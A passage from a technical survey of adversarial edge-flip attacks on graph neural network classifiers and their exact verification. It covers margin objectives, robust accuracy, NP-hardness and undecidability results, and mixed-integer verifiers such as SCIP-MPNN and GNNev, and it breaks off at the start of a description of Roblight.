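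| Find the fewest flips that give a negative margin | The robustness radius, which is one less than this number | Two flips, so the radius is 1 |
| Prove that every admissible graph has a positive margin | The classifier is robust at this budget | Possible at budget 1, impossible at budget 2 |

Finding the lowest margin takes more work than deciding whether a classification is robust. Hojny and colleagues therefore stop their solver as soon as it finds a graph with a negative margin or proves that the minimum is positive. If neither happens within two hours for a whole graph, they record a time-out, and robustness remains undecided.

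The lowest margin can also be a wasteful goal for an attacker. On the ring at budget 4, it takes four chords to reach the minimum of −5.5, although two are enough to change the prediction. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, make this objection to attacks on single nodes with a fixed budget. Nodes differ in how robust they are, so any common budget will be too small for some and unnecessarily large for others. They propose to exchange the objective and the constraint:

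minimise Σ **S**[u,v] subject to m(**A** ⊕ **S**) < 0.

The constraint now contains the neural network, which makes the problem harder for standard gradient methods. The MiBTack attack alternates between searching for a low margin within the current budget and adjusting that budget, reducing it if the prediction changed and increasing it if not. It crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, which narrows down the number of flips needed.

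Zhang and colleagues report that MiBTack changed the prediction for every target node, and they use the number of flips to measure each node's robustness. This number is an upper limit on the minimum, because a gradient search can miss a smaller set of flips. If MiBTack needs four flips, the node's robustness radius is at most three.

An exact verifier can determine the radius itself. Lu and colleagues did so for single nodes in four-layer networks under deletion-only attacks. On Cora with sum aggregation, they found a definite radius for 1,244 of 2,708 nodes. The radius was 0 for 580 of these, meaning that deleting one well-chosen edge changed the prediction, and 1 for another 349. A further 1,447 nodes were robust at every budget tried, and the verifier timed out on the remaining 17. Across all five data sets and three kinds of aggregation, no radius they found exceeded 11. They did not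 report radii for whole graphs.

### Bounds from above and below

A solver that cannot find m\* exactly can still bound it. The margin of any admissible graph is an upper bound, because m\* is the minimum over all such graphs. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every admissible graph. A negative upper bound proves that an attack exists, and a positive lower bound is a certificate that no admissible graph is an attack.

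For the ring classifier, a short argument gives a lower bound at any budget. A node's output is at most the number of chords added at that node. Each chord has two ends, so s is at most twice the number of chords, and therefore at most 2Δ. This gives

m\* ≥ 2.5 − 2Δ.

At budget 1 the bound is 0.5, which certifies the prediction without enumerating any graphs. The one-chord graphs have this margin, so the upper and lower bounds meet and m\* = 0.5. At budget 2 the bound is −1.5, which the two-chord graphs attain.

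A cruder but still valid argument ignores the shared budget and lets each of the five nodes gain up to Δ chords. Then s is at most 5Δ and the lower bound is 2.5 − 5Δ. At budget 1 this bound is −2.5, so it does not certify the prediction, even though the classifier is robust. A negative lower bound is therefore not evidence that an attack exists.

Likewise, a positive upper bound is no evidence of robustness. At budget 2, 46 of the ring's 56 graphs have a positive margin. An attacker who tries all 46 and misses the other ten will report a lowest margin of 0.5, the same as the true minimum at budget 1, where the classifier is robust. A failed search therefore proves robustness only if it was exhaustive or comes with a positive lower bound.

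Several certification methods for single nodes use both kinds of bound. For a particular family of models, *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) efficiently computes the exact worst-case margin under local budgets alone. When there is also a global budget, it computes a lower bound instead, which proves robustness if it is positive. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), which deals with feature changes, also extracts a specific set of changes from its lower-bound calculation and runs it through the real network. If the resulting margin is negative, the classifier is not robust. Chen (2024) likewise pairs a certifier that bounds robustness from below with one that bounds it from above. For whole graphs, *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues,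 2020) introduced the first certificate for graph convolutional networks under both local and global budgets.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy extends these verdicts from one graph to a test set. It is the share of test graphs that the classifier gets right and for which no admissible graph changes the prediction. For n test graphs G₁ to Gₙ with true classes y₁ to yₙ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · (number of i with f(G̃) = yᵢ for every G̃ in T(Gᵢ)).

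This formula includes the unmodified graph, which belongs to T(Gᵢ). It also assumes that the true class is the same throughout T(Gᵢ). If the true class varies, the measure rewards over-robustness.

Attacks and certificates bound robust accuracy from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test graphs right, an attack changes 30 of those predictions, and a certificate covers 45 of the remaining 60. Robust accuracy is then between 45% (the certified graphs) and 60% (those that survived the attack). The other 15 graphs are undecided, and a better attack or certificate can only narrow the range. The certified accuracy that Schuchardt and colleagues measured on PROTEINS is a lower bound of this kind.

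The share of robust predictions differs from robust accuracy. Hojny and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both ask whether the predicted class can change, regardless of whether it was correct. If a classifier assigned every graph to the same class, all its predictions would be robust, but its robust accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy.

### Cross-entropy and margin losses

Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy instead of minimising the margin. The cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* allows either objective for whole graphs. With two classes, the choice makes no difference to which graph is best, because

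cross-entropy = log(1 + e^(−m)),

which always rises as the margin m falls. On the ring it is 0.08 without chords, 0.47 with one chord and 1.70 with two.

With three or more classes, the two objectives can prefer different graphs. Take two admissible graphs with these scores, where A is the correct class:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Probability of A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 36% | 0.1 |
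| Second graph | 2 | 2.1 | −3 | 47% | −0.1 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first graph, because class A has a lower probability there than in the second, but the classifier still predicts A. Minimising the margin instead leads the attacker to the second graph, which changes the prediction.

With C classes, the classifier always predicts the correct class if that class has a probability above 1/2, and never does if the probability is below 1/C. Between these values, the probability of the correct class alone does not determine the prediction. For ENZYMES, which has six classes, this range runs from about 17% to 50%. Cross-entropy can still guide a search well, but maximising it does not always show whether an attack exists.

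A common variant of the margin objective is the Carlini–Wagner loss, named after an attack on image classifiers. Xu and colleagues write it as max{margin, −κ}, where the margin is calculated from probabilities and has the same sign as the one calculated from scores. Once the margin falls below −κ, reducing it further does not lower the loss, so κ sets how decisive the error should be.

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a paper on single nodes, defines "classification margin" differently, as the probability of the true class after the attack minus its probability before. One chord on the ring gives about 0.62 − 0.92 = −0.30 by this measure, but the prediction is unchanged, so a negative value does not mean that the attack succeeded.

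The choice of loss matters most when many predictions share one budget. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked all the nodes of a citation network at once with a budget of 1% of its edges. With cross-entropy, the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified, which does not reduce accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner loss doesn't favour nodes close to the decision boundary, so it can waste flips on confident predictions.

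One proposed objective for the attacker to maximise is the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin. It is steepest near a margin of 0 and flattens on both sides, so the attack concentrates on predictions that are about to change. The new losses from the same work could double the strength of an attack. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, pursue the same goal by giving more weight to nodes with smaller certificates.

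These gains should not carry over directly to whole-graph classification. Each test graph usually has its own budget, so the attacks are separate problems, and flips used on one graph do not reduce the number available for another. Geisler and colleagues note that cross-entropy is often sufficient for attacking a single node or image.

### Fixed and retrained parameters

All the formulas so far treat the classifier's parameters θ as constants. This makes evasion a single-level problem, in which the attacker chooses **S** and evaluates the margin. Poisoning has two levels, because the attacker's choice determines the parameters. If D is the altered training data and G is a test graph, a poisoner solves

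min over D of m(G; θ\*(D)), where θ\*(D) = argmin over θ of the training loss on D.

*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula that covers both cases for nodes, links and whole graphs.

Comparing the ring's 56 graphs takes 56 evaluations of a fixed classifier, whereas comparing 56 altered training sets exactly would take 56 training runs. The poisoner may also lack the labels needed to calculate the objective. Wang and colleagues describe a common workaround in node classification, where the poisoner maximises the loss on the training nodes, expecting a model that fails there to fail on the test nodes too.

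Xu and colleagues use a simpler two-level form for a network that its owner can retrain. The attacker chooses flips to minimise an attack loss, while retraining adjusts the parameters to maximise the same loss. Attacking this network is harder than attacking a fixed one, because flips that work against the current parameters may fail after retraining. A certificate also holds for only one set of parameters, so the owner must recompute it each time they retrain the classifier.

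## Why exact search becomes intractable

Checking all 56 graphs within two flips of the five-node ring settles whether its prediction can change. The same method works in principle for any graph, because a flip budget leaves only finitely many candidates, but their number grows quickly. An undirected graph with n nodes has N = n(n − 1)/2 node pairs. If every pair is fragile, a global budget of Δ admits

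C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,Δ)

graphs, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of N. For n = 18, about the size of an average MUTAG molecule, there are 153 pairs. The last column assumes a computer that evaluates a million graphs per second.

| Global budget | Admissible graphs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 11,782 | about 0.01 seconds |
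| 3 | 597,058 | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | about 677 million | 11 minutes |
| 10 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 49 years |

Exact search takes much longer on larger graphs. At 33 nodes, the average for ENZYMES, a budget of 5 allows about 339 billion graphs, and checking them all would take almost four days.

The set of fragile edges affects the number of graphs to search more than the budget does. A MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, so an attacker who can only delete bonds can produce at most 2²⁰ graphs, or about a million, whatever the budget. Most of the growth therefore comes from pairs of nodes that have no edge yet. Liu and colleagues list the size of the fragile set as a practical limitation of their exact verifier. A local budget reduces the number of graphs much less. With 18 nodes and a global budget of 2, a local budget of 1 excludes only the pairs of flips that share a node, which leaves 9,334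 of the 11,782 graphs.

### Fixed budgets, growing budgets and large counts

For a fixed budget Δ, the count grows roughly as n^(2Δ). Doubling the number of nodes multiplies it by about 16 at budget 2 and by about 1,000 at budget 5. This growth is steep but polynomial, so exhaustive search takes polynomial time if the budget doesn't increase with graph size.

Many experiments let the budget grow with the graph, for example by setting it to a percentage of the edges. The exponent in the number of candidate graphs then grows too, so no polynomial bounds that number. For a graph with n nodes and a budget of n edge flips, there are at least ((n − 1)/2)ⁿ candidates.

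A problem with many candidates can still be easy, because an algorithm may not need to check them all. In a two-class classifier with one message-passing layer, sum aggregation, sum pooling and no ReLU, each flip changes the margin by a fixed amount, whatever other flips the attacker makes. To find the lowest margin, the attacker calculates this amount for each pair of nodes, sorts the results and makes the flips that lower the margin most, up to Δ of them. With 18 nodes and a budget of 10, the attacker calculates 153 amounts instead of checking about 10¹⁵ graphs.

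This shortcut fails with ReLU because the effect of one flip can depend on other flips. In the ring, deleting an edge has no effect on its own, but it cancels half the effect of a chord that ends at the same node. Showing that no other shortcut exists requires an argument about all possible algorithms.

### NP-completeness and coNP-completeness

The attack problem is to decide, given a classifier, a graph, a set of fragile edges and a budget, whether some admissible graph changes the prediction. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the changed graph, which a computer can check by counting the flips and running the classifier.

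A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all in polynomial time, and most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists. Proving robustness is the attack problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is coNP-complete if the attack problem is NP-complete. Lu and colleagues use "NP-complete" in their main text and "coNP-complete" in their proof.

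An attacker can prove success with a single graph, but a robust prediction may have no proof short enough to check in polynomial time. If every robust prediction had such a proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### The reduction from subset sum

Lu and colleagues prove that the attack problem is hard for single nodes by translating subset sum into it. Subset sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers s₁, …, sₙ add up to a positive integer target t.

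1. Create a node v with feature 0. The attacker wants to change its predicted class.
2. For each integer sᵢ, create a node uᵢ with feature sᵢ. Also create a node u₀ with feature −t.
3. Draw an edge from each of these n + 1 nodes to v.
4. Allow the attacker to delete up to n of these edges and to change nothing else.

The classifier has two layers. Let x be the sum of the features of all nodes that still have an edge to v. The first layer gives v two numbers, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which add up to |x|. The second layer outputs 1/2 as the score of class 1 and |x| as the score of class 2. Since all features are integers, |x| is either 0 or at least 1, so the classifier predicts class 1 exactly when x = 0.

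Before any deletion, x is the sum of all the integers minus t. If this is 0, the full set is a solution and there is nothing left to decide. Otherwise the classifier predicts class 2, and an attack succeeds exactly when subset sum has a solution:

- Suppose some of the integers add up to t. The attacker keeps their edges and the edge from u₀, and deletes the rest. Then x = t − t = 0 and the prediction changes to class 1. At least one integer stays, so this takes at most n − 1 deletions.
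- Suppose an attack succeeds, so x = 0. At least one edge remains, because the budget is n and there are n + 1 edges. The edge from u₀ must be among those that remain, since all the other features are positive and could not add up to 0 without it. The remaining integers therefore add up to t.

The budget of n deletions matters in the second case because an attacker with n + 1 could remove every edge. That would make x an empty sum and change the prediction to class 1 whatever the integers are, so the attack would succeed even when the subset-sum problem has no solution.

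The published proof contains two small errors that do not affect the result. It refers to class 1 in several places where class 2 is correct, and it omits the case in which all the integers add up to t.

The translation takes little time, since the graph has only n + 2 nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding attacks would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time. The network is the same for every set of integers and every target, so the problem is hard even for one fixed network with two layers and at most two numbers per node.

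With mean aggregation, the same construction needs larger features. Dividing x by the number of remaining neighbours could turn a non-zero sum into a fraction below 1/2, and the classifier would wrongly switch to class 1. Lu and colleagues prevent this by multiplying every feature by n + 1. At most n + 1 neighbours remain, so a non-zero mean has an absolute value of at least 1. For max aggregation, their network needs a separate input feature for each integer. It therefore grows with the problem, so the proof does not show hardness for one fixed network.

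### An example where greedy deletion fails

For the integers 4, 5 and 8 with target 8, node v has four neighbours, with features 4, 5, 8 and −8, and the attacker may delete three edges. The features initially sum to 9, so class 2 scores 9 and class 1 scores 1/2.

At each step, a greedy attacker deletes the edge whose removal lowers the score of class 2 the most. Deleting the edge from 4 gives a score of 5, from 5 gives 4, from 8 gives 1 and from −8 gives 17, so the attacker deletes the edge from 8. Any further deletion would then raise the score.

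| Deleted neighbours | Sum x | Score of class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 9 | class 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | class 2 |
| 8 and 4 | −3 | 3 | class 2 |
| 8 and 5 | −4 | 4 | class 2 |
| 8 and −8 | 9 | 9 | class 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | class 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | class 1 |

The successful attack deletes the edges from 4 and 5. Its first deletion looks worse than the greedy choice, but the resulting graph is the only one of the 15 admissible graphs that changes the prediction. A greedy attacker who uses all three deletions also fails, ending with a score of 5.

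Trying all pairs of deletions would solve this example. But any method that looks ahead a fixed number of steps runs in polynomial time, so it fails on some other set of integers unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Extending the proof to whole graphs

Lu and colleagues do not state this result for whole graphs, but their construction extends to them with one change. The edges point only into v, so every other node has an empty sum and outputs 0. The change is needed because the second layer would produce the constant 1/2 at every node, and sum pooling would add these copies up to (n + 2)/2, which depends on the problem.

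The fix is to move the constant from the second layer to the final linear layer, after pooling. Node v then contributes |x| to the pooled sum and the other nodes contribute 0, so class 2 again scores |x| and class 1 scores 1/2. The rest of the proof stays the same. Finding an attack on a whole-graph classifier is therefore NP-complete, and proving robustness is coNP-complete, even for one fixed network.

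The construction also works for undirected graphs. Each outer node then receives the feature of v, which is 0, and still outputs 0.

Even a rough estimate of the lowest margin, m\*, is hard to compute. The margin here is |x| − 1/2, so m\* is −1/2 if the integers have a solution and at least 1/2 if they don't. An estimate with an error below 1/2 would distinguish these cases and so solve subset sum. A certification method that always finishes in polynomial time must therefore leave some robust graphs uncertified, unless P = NP.

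### Large numbers and small features

Subset sum is hard only when the integers are very large. For small integers, a simple method goes through them one at a time and records which totals are reachable so far. With 4, 5 and 8, the reachable totals are 0 and 4 after the first integer and 0, 4, 5 and 9 after the second, and the third adds 8, 12, 13 and 17. The work grows with the size of the target, not with the number of subsets. Lohrey (2026), in *Parameterized Subset Sum for Integers and Solvable Permutation Groups*, cites algorithms whose running time is almost proportional to the number of integers plus the target. The reduction therefore relies on features with many digits, whereas a molecule's features typically just mark each atom's element with zeros and a one.

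The problem remains hard even when the features are small. A second construction, which is not in Lu and colleagues' paper but is easy to check, starts from set cover. This NP-complete problem asks whether at most k of the given sets together contain every element. Build an undirected graph with one hub node, one node per set and one node per element, and join each set to its elements. The attacker may add up to k edges between the hub and the set nodes, and each added edge marks a set as chosen. Two binary features mark the hub and the element nodes. The network works as follows.

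1. The first layer gives each node the number of hubs among its neighbours, which is 1 for a chosen set and 0 for every other node. It also keeps the mark for elements.
2. The second layer subtracts the number of chosen sets among a node's neighbours from its element mark and applies ReLU. The result is 1 for an element that no chosen set contains and 0 for every other node.
3. Sum pooling counts these uncovered elements. The count is the score of class 2, and class 1 always scores 1/2.

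At first no set is chosen, so every element is uncovered and the classifier predicts class 2. The prediction changes exactly when the chosen sets together contain every element. Finding an attack on a fixed whole-graph classifier is therefore NP-complete even if all features are 0 or 1. Max aggregation gives the same result, because the prediction depends only on whether each element has at least one chosen set among its neighbours.

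### Small budgets and parameterised complexity

Exhaustive search takes polynomial time for each fixed budget Δ, but the exponent 2Δ grows with the budget. Parameterised complexity is the study of when such growth can be avoided. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(Δ)·n^c steps, where f can be any computable function and the exponent c is the same for every budget. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that probably have no such algorithm, so proving that a problem is hard for any of these classes is evidence that it has none either.

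Published results of this kind concern related problems rather than attacks on graph neural networks, but some carry over. Lohrey proves a W[2]-hardness result by reduction from set cover, with the number of chosen sets as the parameter. In the construction above, choosing k sets takes exactly k flips, so the attack problem is also W[2]-hard when the budget is the parameter. The exponent therefore almost certainly must grow with the budget.

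Subset sum leads to a similar conclusion for single nodes. It is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of chosen integers, and Lohrey proves that it belongs to W[2]. In the reduction by Lu and colleagues, the budget is large because the attacker deletes the integers outside the solution. Changing the feature of u₀ from −t to t minus the sum of all the integers means that the deleted integers must add up to t instead. First adding a large constant to every integer, and k times that constant to the target, ensures that only sets of exactly k integers can reach the target. A budget of k is then enough, so the attack problem is W[1]-hard in the budget.

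Despite these results, there may be a faster method than checking every graph. *Losing Weight by Gaining Edges* (2013) points out that some W[1] problems can be solved much faster than by trying all subsets of size k. One example is finding k nodes in a graph that are all neighbours of each other.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether an ordinary ReLU network with ℓ ≥ 2 layers gives a positive output for some real-valued input is W[ℓ − 1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, d. The simple method examines every region of inputs on which the network is linear. With at most n neurons per hidden layer, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. They also show that this method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that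 satisfiability problems require exponential time. These results are more relevant to feature changes than to edge flips, because a graph neural network on a graph with fixed edges is an ordinary network whose inputs are the features.

### Graphs of unbounded size

Some verification problems are harder still because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always terminates with the correct answer. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove this for the problem of determining whether any graph, of any size, makes a given whole-graph classifier produce a given output.

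Their proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given several kinds of tile, each with an upper and a lower word, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles spells the same text in both rows. Sälzer and Lange give the example of the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, which in the order 1, 3, 1, 2 spell aabbaaabb in both rows. They encode such a solution as a graph, with one chain of nodes for the letters of each row and extra nodes and edges that mark where the tiles begin. They then build a classifier that outputs 0 exactly when its input encodes a correct solution. An algorithm that could tell whether some graph makes such a classifier output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem.

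A solution may need arbitrarily many tiles, so there is no size at which a search could safely stop. A finite flip budget avoids this problem because it makes T(G) finite, so a program can evaluate every graph in it. Sälzer and Lange say that their theorem does not contradict earlier work on the robustness of graph classifiers, which always limits the number of changes. Limiting the number of injected nodes also keeps the set of edge structures finite. If an attacker could inject any number of nodes, exhaustive search might never end.

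Limiting node degree does not make the problem decidable for whole graphs, because the encoding already works for graphs in which no node has more than four neighbours. For single nodes, however, a degree limit does make it decidable, because the part of the graph that can affect the prediction has only finitely many possible shapes.

Later work shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on the kind of network and the allowed graphs. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies quantised networks, which store each number in a fixed number of bits. These networks classify single nodes but have a global readout, which gives every node a summary of the whole graph. Verifying them over all graphs is NEXPTIME-complete or coNEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one phrases the question. NEXPTIME is the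 exponential-time counterpart of NP and is provably different from it. With a limit on the number of nodes, the problem becomes NP-complete or coNP-complete.

*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) considers classifiers that label single nodes and have no readout, on graphs of limited degree where features can be any fractions. Satisfiability for these classifiers is NEXPTIME-hard even if no node has more than three neighbours. In the table, PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

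| Graphs to search | Classifier | Complexity of finding a graph with the unwanted output |
|---|---|---|
| Within a flip budget of one graph | Single nodes or whole graphs, exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| Any graph up to a given number of nodes | Single nodes, quantised, with global readout | NP-complete |
| Any graph | Single nodes, quantised, without global readout | PSPACE-complete |
| Any graph of limited degree | Single nodes, exact arithmetic, without global readout | NEXPTIME-complete |
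| Any graph | Single nodes, quantised, with global readout | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any graph | Whole graphs, exact arithmetic | undecidable |

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm can be right about every classifier and graph, unless every problem in NP has such an algorithm. This is a worst-case result, so a particular molecule may still be easy to attack or certify. In the reductions, the weights, features and edges are chosen to encode another problem, and training on real data need not produce anything similar.

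Hardness therefore does not stop attackers, who need only one changed graph that fools the classifier and can choose easy targets. On MUTAG with sum aggregation, Lu and colleagues found that an attack exists for all but 58 of 1,128 combinations of graph and budget, although a budget of 5 allows hundreds of millions of graphs for a typical molecule. In their single-node experiments, a simple test that runs the classifier on candidate graphs found a counterexample with very little search in most of the non-robust cases.

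In robust cases the search cannot stop early, because it has to rule out every admissible graph. Lu and colleagues measured how the work grows with the number of fragile edges, |F|, by writing the number of search steps as 2^(α(|F|+1)). In the worst case α is close to 1, and each additional fragile edge doubles the work. For single nodes in Cora, with sum aggregation and deletions only, α averaged 0.29, which corresponds to about 22% more work per edge. This growth is far slower than in the worst case but still exponential. The average somewhat understates the growth, because it includes only the cases that every version of their program could solve.

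## Exact solvers and certificates

Proving robustness is coNP-complete, but an exact verifier need not check every admissible graph separately. If a bound shows that no graph with a particular added edge can change the prediction, the verifier can discard all those graphs at once. Three exact verifiers for graph neural networks, SCIP-MPNN, GNNev and Roblight, work this way. Other methods calculate a single bound and stop, which is faster but sometimes gives no answer.

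### The attack as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for these programs already exist, so Hojny and colleagues write the attack as such a program. The variables are the entries of the adjacency matrix, each 0 or 1, and every number the network computes. Flip budgets are already linear constraints, so only ReLU and the product of an edge variable and a neighbour's feature need to be rewritten in linear form.

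For the product, let a be the edge variable and x the feature, and suppose that x lies between l and h. A new variable p takes the place of a·x, with these constraints:

- l·a ≤ p ≤ h·a
- x − h·(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first line forces p to be 0. If a = 1, the second line forces p to equal x. So p always equals a·x, although no constraint multiplies two unknowns. These are called "big-M" constraints, after the large constant M that ensures a constraint has no effect when it should not apply. Here l and h take the place of M.

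ReLU gets a switch, a binary variable t. Let z be the input to ReLU, y its output, and L and H the limits of z, with L below 0 and H above it. The constraints are:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ H·t and y ≤ z − L·(1 − t)

With t = 0 the output must be 0, which is possible only if z is not positive. With t = 1 the output must equal z, which is possible only if z is not negative. If the limits on z prevent it from changing sign, the solver can fix t in advance.

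For a whole-graph classifier, sum or mean pooling and the final layer are already linear. The objective is the score of the original class minus the score of one other class.

### Bounds and branching

The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is much easier to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the margin because it still allows every feasible solution of the original problem. If the bound is positive, the prediction is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats the process on each branch. This procedure is called branch and bound.

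The tightness of the first bound depends on the limits L and H in the big-M constraints. When t can be a fraction, the ReLU constraints allow y to be as large as H·(z − L)/(H − L). In the five-node ring, the input to ReLU is the degree minus 2. If the limits ignore the budget, a node can have zero to four neighbours, so L = −2 and H = 2. For an unmodified node, with z = 0, the relaxation then allows an output of 1 instead of 0. At a global budget of 1, the excess across all nodes allows s to reach 6, and the lower bound on the margin is −3.5.

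But one flip can change a degree by at most 1, so the limits can be −1 and 1, which improves the lower bound to −1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the solver still has to branch. Setting chord 1–3 to 1 uses up the budget and determines every degree. If the solver then recalculates the limits, the bound for the branch is exactly 0.5.

### Tightening the bounds with the budget

Hojny and colleagues tighten the bounds in two ways. Static tightening accounts for the local budget before the solver starts. Aggressive tightening repeats the calculation at every branch and also uses the decisions made so far.

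They illustrate both with node 0 in a graph of six nodes, each with one feature. Node 0 starts with itself and nodes 1 and 2 as neighbours, and its budget allows three changes. The solver has already removed node 1, kept node 2, left out node 3 and added node 4. With a weight of 1 and no bias, the following feature ranges reproduce the bounds in their example.

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
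| Feature range | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | −4 to −3 | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 |
| Neighbour at the start | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

1. The basic method ignores the budget. For the lower bound it adds up every negative lower limit, −4 − 3 − 2 = −9, and for the upper bound every positive upper limit, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Reaching −9 would take six changes, because the node would have to lose all three neighbours and gain the other three.
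2. Static tightening starts from the original neighbours, whose lower limits add up to 6, and makes the three changes that reduce this sum the most. Adding node 3 subtracts 4, adding node 4 subtracts 3 and removing node 2 subtracts 3, which gives −4. The upper bound remains 9, since the original neighbours already give the highest sum.
3. Aggressive tightening starts from the current neighbours, nodes 0, 2 and 4, whose lower limits add up to 1. Two of the three changes are spent, and only nodes 0 and 5 are still undecided. Adding node 5 gives −1. The upper limits of the current neighbours add up to 4, and no remaining change can raise that.

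The range therefore shrinks from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9] and then to [−1, 4].

### Results on ENZYMES and MUTAG

Hojny and colleagues tested classifiers with three message-passing layers of width 16 (each node's vector has 16 entries), followed by sum pooling and a linear layer. They used two solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial Gurobi, with a limit of two hours per problem. Each problem combines one graph with one global budget, from 1% to 10% of the edges. The table gives the results for their smallest degree-dependent local budget, s = 2, with average times in seconds.

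| Solver and bounds | ENZYMES: solved of 5,915 | Time | MUTAG: solved of 1,589 | Time | Time on the 44 robust MUTAG problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, basic | 5,579 | 606 | 1,575 | 680 | 798 |
| SCIP, static | 5,831 | 231 | 1,589 | 196 | 336 |
| SCIP, aggressive | 5,817 | 246 | 1,589 | 208 | 238 |
| Gurobi, basic | 5,892 | 86 | 1,589 | 35 | 162 |
| Gurobi, static | 5,895 | 75 | 1,589 | 60 | 74 |

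Static tightening made SCIP about three times as fast and let it solve 266 more problems. On MUTAG, it slowed Gurobi down overall but more than halved Gurobi's time on the robust problems. Good bounds help prove that no attack exists, but only 44 of the 1,589 MUTAG problems were robust. For the rest, the solver only had to find one attack.

Tighter bounds can also take more time to compute than they save. On the 44 robust MUTAG problems, Hojny and colleagues tried a slower method that solves a separate linear program for each bound. Computing the bounds took 6,045 seconds per problem and reduced SCIP's solving time from 336 to 332 seconds.

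The share of problems that are robust depends heavily on the threat model. A smaller s allows fewer nodes to take part in a flip. On ENZYMES, 60% of the problems were robust at s = 2, 27% at s = 3 and 10% at s = 4.

The MUTAG figure of 44 robust problems at s = 2 is also incomplete. Hojny and colleagues left out 291 of the 1,880 problems because the two solvers gave inconsistent results, partly due to a bug in Gurobi that its developers have since fixed. At s = 3, they left out only 40 and found 68 robust problems. A larger s only adds admissible graphs, so those 68 must also be robust at s = 2, assuming the trained network was the same. At least 24 of the omitted problems were therefore robust, and the true number at s = 2 lies between 68 and 335 of 1,880, or 4% to 18%.

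### Max and mean aggregation

SCIP-MPNN, the verifier by Hojny and colleagues, supports only sum aggregation. Liu and colleagues extend the approach to max and mean in their Gurobi-based verifier, GNNev. Max and mean are harder to bound because the effect of adding or removing a neighbour depends on which other neighbours are present.

In their example, a node has three neighbours. The attacker cannot remove the first, whose feature is between 0 and 1. With a budget of one change, the attacker can either remove one of the other two, whose features range from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5, or add one of two new neighbours, whose features range from −3 to 4 and from −2 to 2.

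| Aggregation | Range without the budget | Range with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Max | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

The lower bound for max rises to 2 because the attacker can remove only one of the two removable neighbours, and the other contributes at least 2. The mean is lowest when the attacker adds the neighbour whose feature can be −3, which gives (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds are possible from the feature ranges alone.

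GNNev also gives the solver the network in stages. It starts with only the last message-passing layer and the steps after it, together with the ranges already calculated for that layer's inputs, and checks whether a rival class could reach the original class's score. If not, the prediction is robust, because the constraints left out could only make an attack harder. Otherwise, GNNev adds the constraints for the layer before and checks again, continuing back to the first layer if necessary. A positive result proves that an attack exists only once all the layers are included.

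This order saves the most work for single nodes, because each earlier layer brings in more of the surrounding network. Whole-graph classification involves every node from the start, so only the number of layers can shrink. The results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks, with up to two deletions and a 300-second time limit. GNNev was faster on the vast majority of single-node tasks. For whole-graph classification on ENZYMES, it was faster on 54.8% of the solvable tasks, and only GNNev finished 6.1% of them.

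### Roblight

Roblight, a program by Lu and colleagues, searches through the edge flips without a general-purpose solver and calculates simple bounds as it goes.

1. Mark every fragile pair as undecided.
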